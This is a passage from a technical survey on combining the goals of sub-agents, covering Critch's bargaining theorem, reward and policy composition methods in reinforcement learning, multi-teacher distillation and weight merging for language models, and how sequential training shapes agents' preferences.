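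The parties accept this because each expects to predict better than the other. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot can in effect settle a bet between them by giving Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing. Fixed weights can't produce this policy, because the robot would then treat red and green cakes alike.

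Desai, Critch and Russell built such an agent and tested it in a grid world (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground is slippery, so that one move in five fails. In a world without slipping, the agent set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On slippery ground, eight successes in a row would have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a slippery world, one failed move permanently reduced the first party's weight to zero.

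Desai and colleagues also tracked what the losing party expected to receive. Its expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal, which might tempt a real party to end the cooperation even if both parties had welcomed the bargain at the start.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that the outcome is socially suboptimal when the machine knows more than the parties do. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake looks, while sharing produces 40. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, then by its beliefs each party should expect 15 from the bet, not 27. Pitis suggests trying to bring the parties' beliefs together. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so the two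 positions conflict only when the disagreement persists. The question then is whether the machine should serve the parties by their own beliefs or by better ones. The case for better beliefs seems stronger for sub-agents inside one system, because the designer judges the result by what actually happens.

The theorem also assumes that the parties report their beliefs and utilities truthfully. Critch lists the incentive to lie among the problems left to solve. Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal in order to get a higher starting weight. A party can also gain by lying about beliefs. Suppose that Alice and Bob have equal starting weights and both really think red is 90% likely. If both say so, the robot always shares the cake, and Bob gets 20. If Bob instead claims that red is only 60% likely, the robot still shares a red cake but gives him all of a green one, because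 his stated beliefs predicted green better than Alice's. By his true beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, while Alice's expectation falls to 18.

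## Combining the goals before learning the behaviour

Voting, bidding and bargaining all combine what the sub-agents recommend or report. Another approach is to combine their goals into one, then plan or learn a single behaviour for that goal. The main argument for this approach is that merging several rational behaviours does not, in general, produce a rational one.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) starts from two properties of goals. The first is that goals control rational behaviour, so someone who wants to run the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up on the day. The second is that goals combine with each other and with new knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury will lengthen their practice runs gradually, and one who learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. It does not follow that the behaviours combine as easily as the goals.

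In their counterexample, a rat has two goals. Goal A is to get a big cheese and a small blue one, and goal B is to get the same big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese is 4 metres straight ahead, the blue one is 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, and the pink one is 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. The best route for A bends left and the best route for B bends right, so if the rat averages the two, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it visits the blue, pink and big cheeses in that order, walking about 9.7 metres.

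Abel and Ho explain the gap with the linguistic distinction between syntax, which covers how expressions combine, and semantics, which covers what they mean. In reinforcement learning, rewards are the syntax of a goal, and its meaning is a ranking of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order. A simple rule for combining rewards therefore need not match any simple rule for combining the policies those rewards favour.

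The example rules out averaging the old behaviours, but they can still be useful. The rat takes the best route if it follows behaviour A to the blue cheese and then switches to behaviour B, which leads it on to the pink cheese and the big one. However, it needs a plan for the combined goal to know when to switch. Researchers have proved that in some special cases a fixed rule can merge finished behaviours without such a plan.

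### Mixing controllers by their expected cost

In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov (2009) found a class of problems in which a mixture of finished controllers is exactly optimal. In these problems, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x) if the controller does nothing. The controller can replace these probabilities with others, u(x′|x), but cannot make impossible moves possible. It incurs a penalty that grows the further u departs from p, as well as a penalty q(x) in each state and a final penalty f(x) where it stops.

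Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. The usual equation for v contains a minimum, so solutions to it do not add up. Todorov instead works with the "desirability" of a state, z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which satisfies

exp(q(x)) × z(x) = E[z(x′)]

where E averages over the uncontrolled drift. This equation is linear, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

Suppose that several tasks share the same drift, state costs and stopping states, and differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. If the new task has the final cost

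f(x) = −log[w₁ × exp(−f₁(x)) + w₂ × exp(−f₂(x)) + …]

then the best controller for it is a mixture of the old ones, in which controller k has the share

w_k × z_k(x) / [w₁ × z₁(x) + w₂ × z₂(x) + …]

For example, if an arm can reach the left target at a cost of 1 and the right target at a cost of 3, and the weights are equal, the left controller gets 88% of the mixture and the right one 12%. Todorov mixed the controllers for two targets in a simulated two-joint arm. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could change targets if something pushed it on the way.

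The assumptions are restrictive. In the rabbit world, the state includes the wolf's position, so Todorov's controller would have to be able to change the wolf's moves as well as the rabbit's, at a penalty. The combined goal also resembles "reach the left target or the right one", because its final cost is low wherever any one of the component costs is low.

### Averaging soft Q-values

A robot more often has to satisfy several goals at once. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that Todorov's rule would let a robot either move to a target or avoid an obstacle, when it should do both. They define the combined reward as the average of the component rewards, and approximate its Q-values by averaging the components' Q-values.

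The approximation has a guarantee because their agents also earn a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied their choices are. The best policy then gives every action some chance, in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. For two such policies π₁ and π₂, with α = 1, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

where Q* is the true best value for the combined reward. The average is never too low, for much the same reason that summed Q-learning overestimates. The gap C satisfies

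C(s, a) = γ × E[d(s′) + max C(s′, a′)]

where d(s′) measures how much the two policies disagree in the next state. A second bound, built from C in a similar way, limits how much reward the merged policy can lose.

The bound depends heavily on how much the two policies disagree. Suppose there are two moves, and in every state one policy goes left 90% of the time while the other goes right 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, d is 1.02, C is 9.2, and the merged policy may lose up to 83. If each policy favours its move only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 3.3. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than about 17 even with the entropy bonus, so a limit of 83 guarantees nothing. For two deterministic policies that choose different actions, d is infinite. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably quite loose.

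Their experiments went better than the bound suggests. They trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a real robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle, then ran each ten times with the obstacle in the way. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in 30% of runs, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The merged policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. The two policies were easy to combine, though, because the avoidance policy also earned reward for moving towards the target block.

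In a simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues merged a policy that pushed a cylinder to a chosen horizontal position with one that pushed it to a chosen vertical position. For the three combined targets, the merged policies missed by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 on average, while policies trained directly on the combined goals missed by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18. Entropy helps here because a policy trained only on the horizontal position keeps all vertical positions open. But deterministic policies, to which the bound doesn't apply, also merged well on this task.

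### AND, OR and NOT

Averaging rewards only approximates combining tasks with "and". Suppose an agent in a four-room house has learned two tasks, one to stop in either of the top rooms and the other to stop in either of the left rooms. In each task, it gets a reward of 2 for stopping in one of the target rooms and −0.1 for stopping in any other room.

| Room | "Top" task | "Left" task | Average | Top and left |
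|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | −0.1 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| Bottom left | −0.1 | 2 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| Bottom right | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the agent is in the top right room, 12 steps from the top left one, the average reward is higher for staying (0.95) than for walking (2 − 1.2 = 0.8), so the agent stops in the wrong room.

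Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to combine such tasks exactly. Ordinary Q-values are not enough, because they cover only the best goal for the task, usually the nearest. An agent in the top right room that has learned the "top" task may have no information about how to reach the top left room. Their agent instead learns an extended Q-value, Q(s, g, a), for taking action a in state s while heading for goal g, with a large penalty for stopping at any other goal. For every s, g and a, the values combine as follows:

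- A or B: the larger of Q_A and Q_B
- A and B: the smaller of Q_A and Q_B
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

Q_all is the value function for the task in which every goal is desired, and Q_none is the one for the task in which no goal is. The agent then takes the action with the highest value for any single goal.

The resulting policy is optimal if the tasks have the same states, actions and deterministic moves, rewards differ only at the goals, each goal has one of two rewards, and there is no discounting. In the four-room house, an agent that had learned only the "top" and "left" tasks could solve all 16 logical combinations of them, including "top or left but not both". Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method in a video game, where the agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Without further training, it could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue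 or square but not both.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the agent needs only Q_all and Q_none. For any task, it can take the values for each wanted goal from Q_all and for each unwanted goal from Q_none. This supports the case for combining goals first, because the method applies the logic to lists of goals and then looks up how to reach each one, although it had appeared to merge behaviours.

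The guarantee fails when moves have random results. Suppose an agent wants to reach goal A, goal B, or either, and has three actions:

| Action | Chance of reaching A | Chance of reaching B | Chance of reaching either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Second | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The third action is best for "A or B" but not for either goal alone, so an agent that compares the goals one at a time never takes it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of wanted goals may need a different action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets. The loss can be smaller in practice. In their test with 16 rooms, both their method and the original scored close to the best possible when the agent's moves rarely slipped, and fell further below it as slips became more common.

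### Choosing among known policies

Many goals are matters of degree. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of carrots and nuts that a rabbit eats in a step:

r = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

The features φ stay the same from task to task, and the weights w define the goal. For each policy π, the agent learns successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect. The policy's Q-value for any goal is then

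Q(s, a) = w₁ × ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ × ψ₂(s, a) + …

When the goal changes, the agent can re-evaluate its old policies by changing the weights, without any new experience.

It combines them by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it computes the value of every action under every known policy, all for the new goal, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises max over i of Q_i(s, a)

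Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every known policy in every state if the Q-values are exact and the environment works the same way as before. If the Q-values are off by up to ε, the resulting policy is worse than the best known policy in any state by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Each Q_i evaluates one policy on the whole goal, so unlike summed Q-learning, this method never adds the values of futures that can't both happen. In the earlier example with two goals worth 1 each, waiting scores 0.9 under either policy and taking a goal scores 1, so the agent takes a goal.

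The new policy can also be better than all the old ones. Suppose a rabbit passes two junctions. At the first it can take 3 carrots or 1 nut, and at the second 1 carrot or 3 nuts. It knows a carrot policy and a nut policy, each of which collects 4 items. Now carrots and nuts both count for 1. Without discounting, the values at the first junction are:

| Policy followed afterwards | Take the carrots | Take the nut |
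|---|---|---|
| Carrot policy | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Nut policy | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The rabbit takes the carrots because 6 is the highest value. At the second junction it takes the nuts, so it collects 6 items.

The method can also miss the best plan. Suppose the rabbit can go straight to 10 carrots, go straight to 10 nuts, or cross a bridge and then choose 8 carrots, 8 nuts, or a mixed patch with 7 of each. The mixed patch is worth 14 under the new goal. But after crossing, the carrot policy would take the 8 carrots and the nut policy would take the 8 nuts, so crossing scores only 8 and the rabbit settles for 10. If it started on the far side of the bridge, it would choose the mixed patch, because the method considers every possible next action but only the known policies for what happens after that. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* uses this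 kind of difference to distinguish people who reuse old solutions from people who consider every possible solution.

Barreto and colleagues also limit the loss compared with the best policy. With exact Q-values, it is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from the new weights to the nearest weights already learned)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bridge example has a limit of 200 and an actual loss of 2.6. The bound confirms that an agent should do well on a goal close to one it has already learned, but it is too loose to predict how well. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

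In one experiment, an agent collected objects in a four-room world while the value of each type of object changed 250 times. With successor features, it earned more than twice the average reward it earned with another method that reused old policies. In another experiment, an agent trained to move a simulated arm to 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8.

### Choosing which policies to learn

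A designer could avoid the problem with the bridge by giving the rabbit a third policy that aims at carrots and nuts equally. To avoid such problems under every weighting, the agent needs a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for each possible set of weights. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that this set often grows exponentially with the number of features.

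They build on a method called the Option Keyboard, in which another learner, the meta-policy, can choose different weights in every state. This lets the rabbit solve the bridge problem with its two original policies. At the start, the meta-policy gives both foods a weight of −1. The nearby patches score −10 each and the bridge scores −8, so the rabbit crosses. The meta-policy then changes both weights to 1, and the rabbit takes the mixed patch.

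Alegre and colleagues add an algorithm that decides which policies the agent should learn. It finds a goal that the meta-policy can't yet handle, learns a policy for it, and repeats until no such goals remain. They prove that the finished system is optimal for every weighted sum of the features and never needs more policies than the convex coverage set contains. It can also solve goals that are not weighted sums if the best policy in each state matches the best policy for some weighting.

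In a mining task with three features, Alegre and colleagues' system came close to the best possible score with only two or three policies. In a robot-arm task, its lead over a method that builds a convex coverage set grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Every method had the same number of interactions with the environment, and theirs used half of them to train the meta-policy. The meta-policy learns from the combined goals, so the method reduces but does not eliminate the learning that those goals require.

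### The cost of combining goals first

Where no guarantee applies, each new mix of goals may need its own training. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the number of mixes grows exponentially with the number of goals. Ten rewards have 1,023 possible combinations, even before they are given different weights. A robot with one fixed purpose needs only one of these, so combining the goals first adds little training. It adds much more for an agent whose priorities keep changing, like an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty.

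Someone also has to write down the combined goal, and a sensible addition can distort it. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, adds a reward for running faster than the day before. The runner can then collect that reward indefinitely by slowing down one day and speeding up the next. The fix is to make the penalty for getting slower equal to the reward for getting faster, so that slowing down and speeding up again gives no net reward.

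Some goals can't be written as an ordinary reward. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based only on the current state and action ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Suppose a robot passes two gates in turn, forever, and must turn the same way at both. Each policy's value is the sum of one number for its turn at the first gate (a for left, b for right) and one for its turn at the second (c for left, d for right). The acceptable policies are worth a + c and b + d, and the others are worth a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones. A reward that also depended on the robot's previous turn would solve the problem, but the robot's state would then have to include that turn.

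## Training one network from several specialists

Sub-agents can also serve as teachers. Developers train each one on its own reward, then train a single network, the student, to behave like all of them. The student then acts alone, so the finished system has no arbitrator. Language-model developers now use this method widely because their rewards are hard to combine into one formula. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but creative writing needs a judge with a list of criteria. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and that a failed run affects only one specialist.

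Merging finished behaviours can fail, as it did when Abel and Ho's rat averaged two routes and missed both small cheeses. Training one network from several specialists, called distillation, usually avoids this problem by giving each task to one teacher. The student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist, so it never has to average them on the same problem.

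### How distillation works

A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the older form of distillation, which Ma and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns from a fixed collection of the teacher's outputs. In on-policy distillation, it learns from its own. With several teachers, the procedure is:

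1. Developers fine-tune a base model on a broad set of examples.
2. They train copies of it with reinforcement learning, one per domain, and freeze these copies as teachers.
3. The student, another copy of the fine-tuned model, answers a prompt.
4. The teacher for that prompt's domain computes how likely it would have been to choose each token in the answer.
5. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, then returns to step 3 with new prompts.

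At each position in the answer, the student's loss is

Σ π(v) × log[π(v)/π_T(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v, π is the student's probability and π_T is the teacher's. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.51. Many systems save computation by looking only at the token the student chose, and use log π_T − log π as a reward for it. In the example, the first token would earn 0.59 and the second −1.61, so the student would become less likely to choose the second.

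The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the student should learn from its own outputs because recorded answers give it no guidance in the situations its own mistakes lead to. A student that has copied only correct proofs, for example, has never learned how to continue after writing a wrong line.

The evidence for this advantage is mixed. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a small student from large teachers on agent tasks. Copying recorded answers recovered 99.3% of the teachers' advantage in their own domains, against 73.3% for on-policy distillation. But scores on other tasks fell by 14.8 points with copying, against 3.3 with on-policy distillation. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues also got higher scores from copying at all three model sizes they tried, although the two methods used different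 amounts of text. Ma and colleagues found the opposite. On-policy distillation may be better at preserving the student's existing abilities than at adding new ones.

### Specialists in recent language models

According to Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) learned from its specialists' recorded outputs. Its successor learned from more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Other developers have used five specialists (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026), seven (*Motif 3*, 2026) and twelve (Solar Open 2).

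Two reports allow a comparison between the student network and its specialist teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes more than ten, including one for office work and one trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. The last column shows the share of the original gap between student and teacher that distillation closed.

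| Model and test | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo: mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| MiMo: programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| MiMo: repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo: tool use (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| MiMo: web search (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
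| Nemotron: command line (Terminal Bench) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| Nemotron: repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron: office work (GDPVal) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| Nemotron: web search (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Nemotron: programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Nemotron: expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

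A student can outperform its teacher in a domain if skills from another domain help. By default, MiMo's developers combine the distillation signal with rewards for correct results, so their student does more than imitate its teachers. Motif 3's developers turned such rewards off, so their student learned only from the teachers' probabilities.

Merging can also lower performance. In creative writing, where MiMo's best teacher was an earlier version of the student, the score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

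The Nemotron developers think that distillation improved the student's score on Humanity's Last Exam only slightly because the teacher had learned kinds of reasoning that the student rarely produces. A teacher that only scores the student's answers can't easily pass on a method that never appears in them. On office work, distillation alone raised the score to only 35.3, but the score reached 46.7 when the developers first trained the student briefly on examples from the teacher's training data.

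Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their mathematics teacher with a much larger and more capable model of different origin. The student's score on AIME 2025 ended at 45.6%, about where it had started, instead of the 51.5% it reached with the original teacher. With another version of the loss, it fell to 0.9%. But a shared origin isn't always necessary. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family, and the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on the kinds of problems it had trained on.

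### Averaging the specialists' weights

A cheaper method combines the specialists' weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a network, without any further training. If θ₀ is the shared starting model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the specialists, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁ × (θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂ × (θ₂ − θ₀) + …

When the λ values add up to 1, this is a weighted average, often called a model soup. "Rewarded soups", a method from 2023, averages models trained on different rewards, so a developer can adjust the balance between the rewards by changing the λ values. In task arithmetic, the λ values can add up to more than 1.

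A two-weight network shows why the shared start matters. Suppose the network multiplies its input by each weight in turn. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both leave the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), turns every input into zero. If two copies instead start at (1, 1), and training moves one to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2), each multiplies its input by 1.2, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), multiplies it by 1.21. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that merging works well while the models stay in a shared basin, a region of nearby weights that all perform well, but that the gains are less reliable for large language models.

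Ma and colleagues compared weight averaging with other methods, and so did *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Both studies used three specialists. In the table, 0% is the student's level before merging and 100% is the level of the separate specialists.

| Method | Ma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 33% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% |
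| One model trained on all the rewards | 88% | 49% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Distillation with a rebalanced loss | not tested | 83% |

The plain average applies only a third of each specialist's change. If each change helped only its own domain, in proportion to the change's size, the average would recover about a third of the improvement, which is roughly what both groups found. Task arithmetic can apply the changes at full strength, but they may then interfere with one another. In Ma and colleagues' test, it matched the specialist in following instructions but closed only 73% of the gap in mathematics. The KAT-Coder-V2.5 developers call this a see-saw effect, in which improving one domain may make another worse.

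Weight merging is still a stronger alternative to distillation than this criticism suggests. Task arithmetic beat basic distillation in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and it beat even the improved form of distillation in Li and colleagues' experiment at every model size. Developers can also combine the two methods, as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) does by averaging the specialists' weights to initialise the student and then distilling the specialists into it.

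### Does the conflict disappear?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the teachers disagree. For every token the student generated, they compared the probabilities that the mathematics, programming and instruction-following teachers gave it. The highest probability was more than about 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving the tokens with the most disagreement out of training lowered the scores slightly, so the disagreements weren't causing the poor result.

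They blame the loss, which gives every token equal weight and so trains the student less on domains with short answers. Instruction-following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, against about 10,500 for mathematics and programming. Correcting this imbalance, shifting training towards whichever domain was furthest behind, and updating the feedback more often raised the recovery from 36% to 83%.

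Li and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. In their 4-billion-parameter student, instruction-following supplied 94% of the initial combined gradient, the signal that changes the weights, and the student lost the mathematics specialist's gains. A difference in how the loss is averaged probably explains much of the contrast. Li and colleagues average it within each answer before averaging across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Their instruction-following teacher also gave feedback that varied far more from token to token.

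This is the reward-scale problem from the rabbit world, moved into training, and Li and colleagues' remedy resembles variance voting. They multiply each domain's feedback by

spread of all the feedback / spread of that domain's feedback

and keep the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. In their 9-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score was 60.2 before distillation, 59.3 after the basic method and 63.3 after rescaling, while the specialist scored 64.6. Most of the benefit came from reducing the influence of instruction-following. In *Nash-MOPD* (2026), which optimises the trade-off between tasks, the student closed 98.4% of its gap to the mathematics teacher on one test, against 67.0% with fixed weights.

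These results show that distillation still needs an arbitrator. During training, the arbitrator is a rule that assigns prompts to teachers, together with a set of weights on their feedback. It is no longer visible once training ends.

Gao and colleagues' finding of little disagreement is also narrow. Skills in mathematics and programming don't conflict as food and safety do, and the teachers all started from the same model. Even rare disagreements can matter, since one token may decide whether a model refuses a request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers that seem more likely to conflict, one trained for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness and safety. Only one of them supervises each answer, depending on the type of task. If an agentic task raises a safety question, the student therefore learns one teacher's preferences rather than a balance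 between the two.

Wang and colleagues trained students on pairs of separate skills, such as programming and reading long documents, then tested them on tasks that need both skills at once. Across three such pairs, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Part of that gap may reflect stronger teachers. But the student that learned programming and long-document reading improved on every test of the separate skills and still did no better than the original model at programming with long documents. Training that routed each prompt to one teacher had taught it both skills, but not how to use them together.

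### Goals that survive later training

A developer can also train one network on each reward in turn. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) warns that the final policy may then depend on the order of the rewards. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following, then mathematics, then software engineering, its mathematics score fell during the last stage.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how sequential training affects an agent's goals. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes and received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Another 96 trained on one goal and then on a second, with 3 million steps per stage.

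Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen, and ran 100 episodes per pair. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score like a chess player's Elo rating, where a larger difference in scores meant a more predictable choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was reached first more often in 89.73% of the rest.

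The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, but these did not simply match their latest goal. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. In this model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal changes those values until the goal's total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0, and the agent learns about every feature equally fast. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A black cross is then already worth 1, so training on it next adds only 0.5 each to "black" and "cross".

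| Trained on | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In this simplified case, the agent trained on both goals reaches the black cross when the cross is the only object in the maze, so it seems to have adopted the new goal. When both objects are present, it prefers the red one. This conflict did not show up during training because the agent never had to choose between the two objects.

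The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Its 57 fitted parameters are shared by all the agents. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted their choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training. A model fitted only to one-stage agents could also predict the preferences of two-stage agents. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so for most preferences, whether an agent had trained on a goal mattered more than when. All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, with one training run each, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to language models.

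## The view that every agent is already a coalition

Brown and Young's agents each had a single network and no separate sub-agents, yet their preferences mixed values left over from different goals. Some theorists of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) go further and argue that a coherent agent is what a well-ordered group of sub-agents looks like from outside. The sub-agents may be groups too, so one theory should cover a person's competing wishes, the person, and the company where the person works.

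The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that nobody yet has good mathematics for agents made of agents. He compares this with the time before game theory, when writers on war, gambling and ethics each understood part of the subject informally. He wants a theory that can describe real situations, represent goals and beliefs, and use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet the last requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Kulveit thinks AI safety needs such a theory because training may leave a model with parts that track different aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the whole may change as these parts interact.

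### When a group counts as one agent

Kulveit considers a group an agent if treating it as one, with beliefs and goals, helps predict what it does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. It compares a detailed causal model of the individuals with a simpler model in which the group is a single decision-maker. The group counts as a collective agent if changes to the detailed model have the same effects as the matching changes to the simple one, and if the single decision-maker responds rationally to some goal.

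Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is an actor-critic learner. The critic tries to predict the reward accurately, and the actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, so neither part aims at the reward itself. The researchers prove that in a one-step task the pair still behaves exactly like one agent that maximises the reward.

Anything behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so everything would pass a careless version of the test. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also ask whether the supposed agent changes its behaviour when its circumstances change. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't adapt in this way if none of its members adapts to changes elsewhere in the system.

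They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it should pollute. They benefit from their own country's pollution and suffer from the world's total pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked whether a model with only five agents, one for each country, could predict the new pollution levels.

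| How each country votes | Error of the five-agent model | Error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With either of the two ordinary voting rules, a country behaves almost like one agent with one goal. When a randomly chosen citizen decides instead, the five-agent model doesn't help. Much of the prediction error in that case is probably due to chance, because preferences alone can't predict which citizen will decide.

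A group that passes this test may still not do well by any central reward. For example, five countries can each act as one agent and still pollute more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

### A committee whose members can each veto a change

According to the coherence theorems, only an agent with a single measure of value avoids waste. Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes a loophole, which is that an agent may have no preference between two options. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap either option for the other if paid a penny, whereas an agent with no preference keeps whichever one it already has.

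A committee can behave this way if every member has a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a later reply to the essay, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell illustrate this with their own tastes in pizza. They share one pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Three of their five toppings are enough to show the effect:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
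| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

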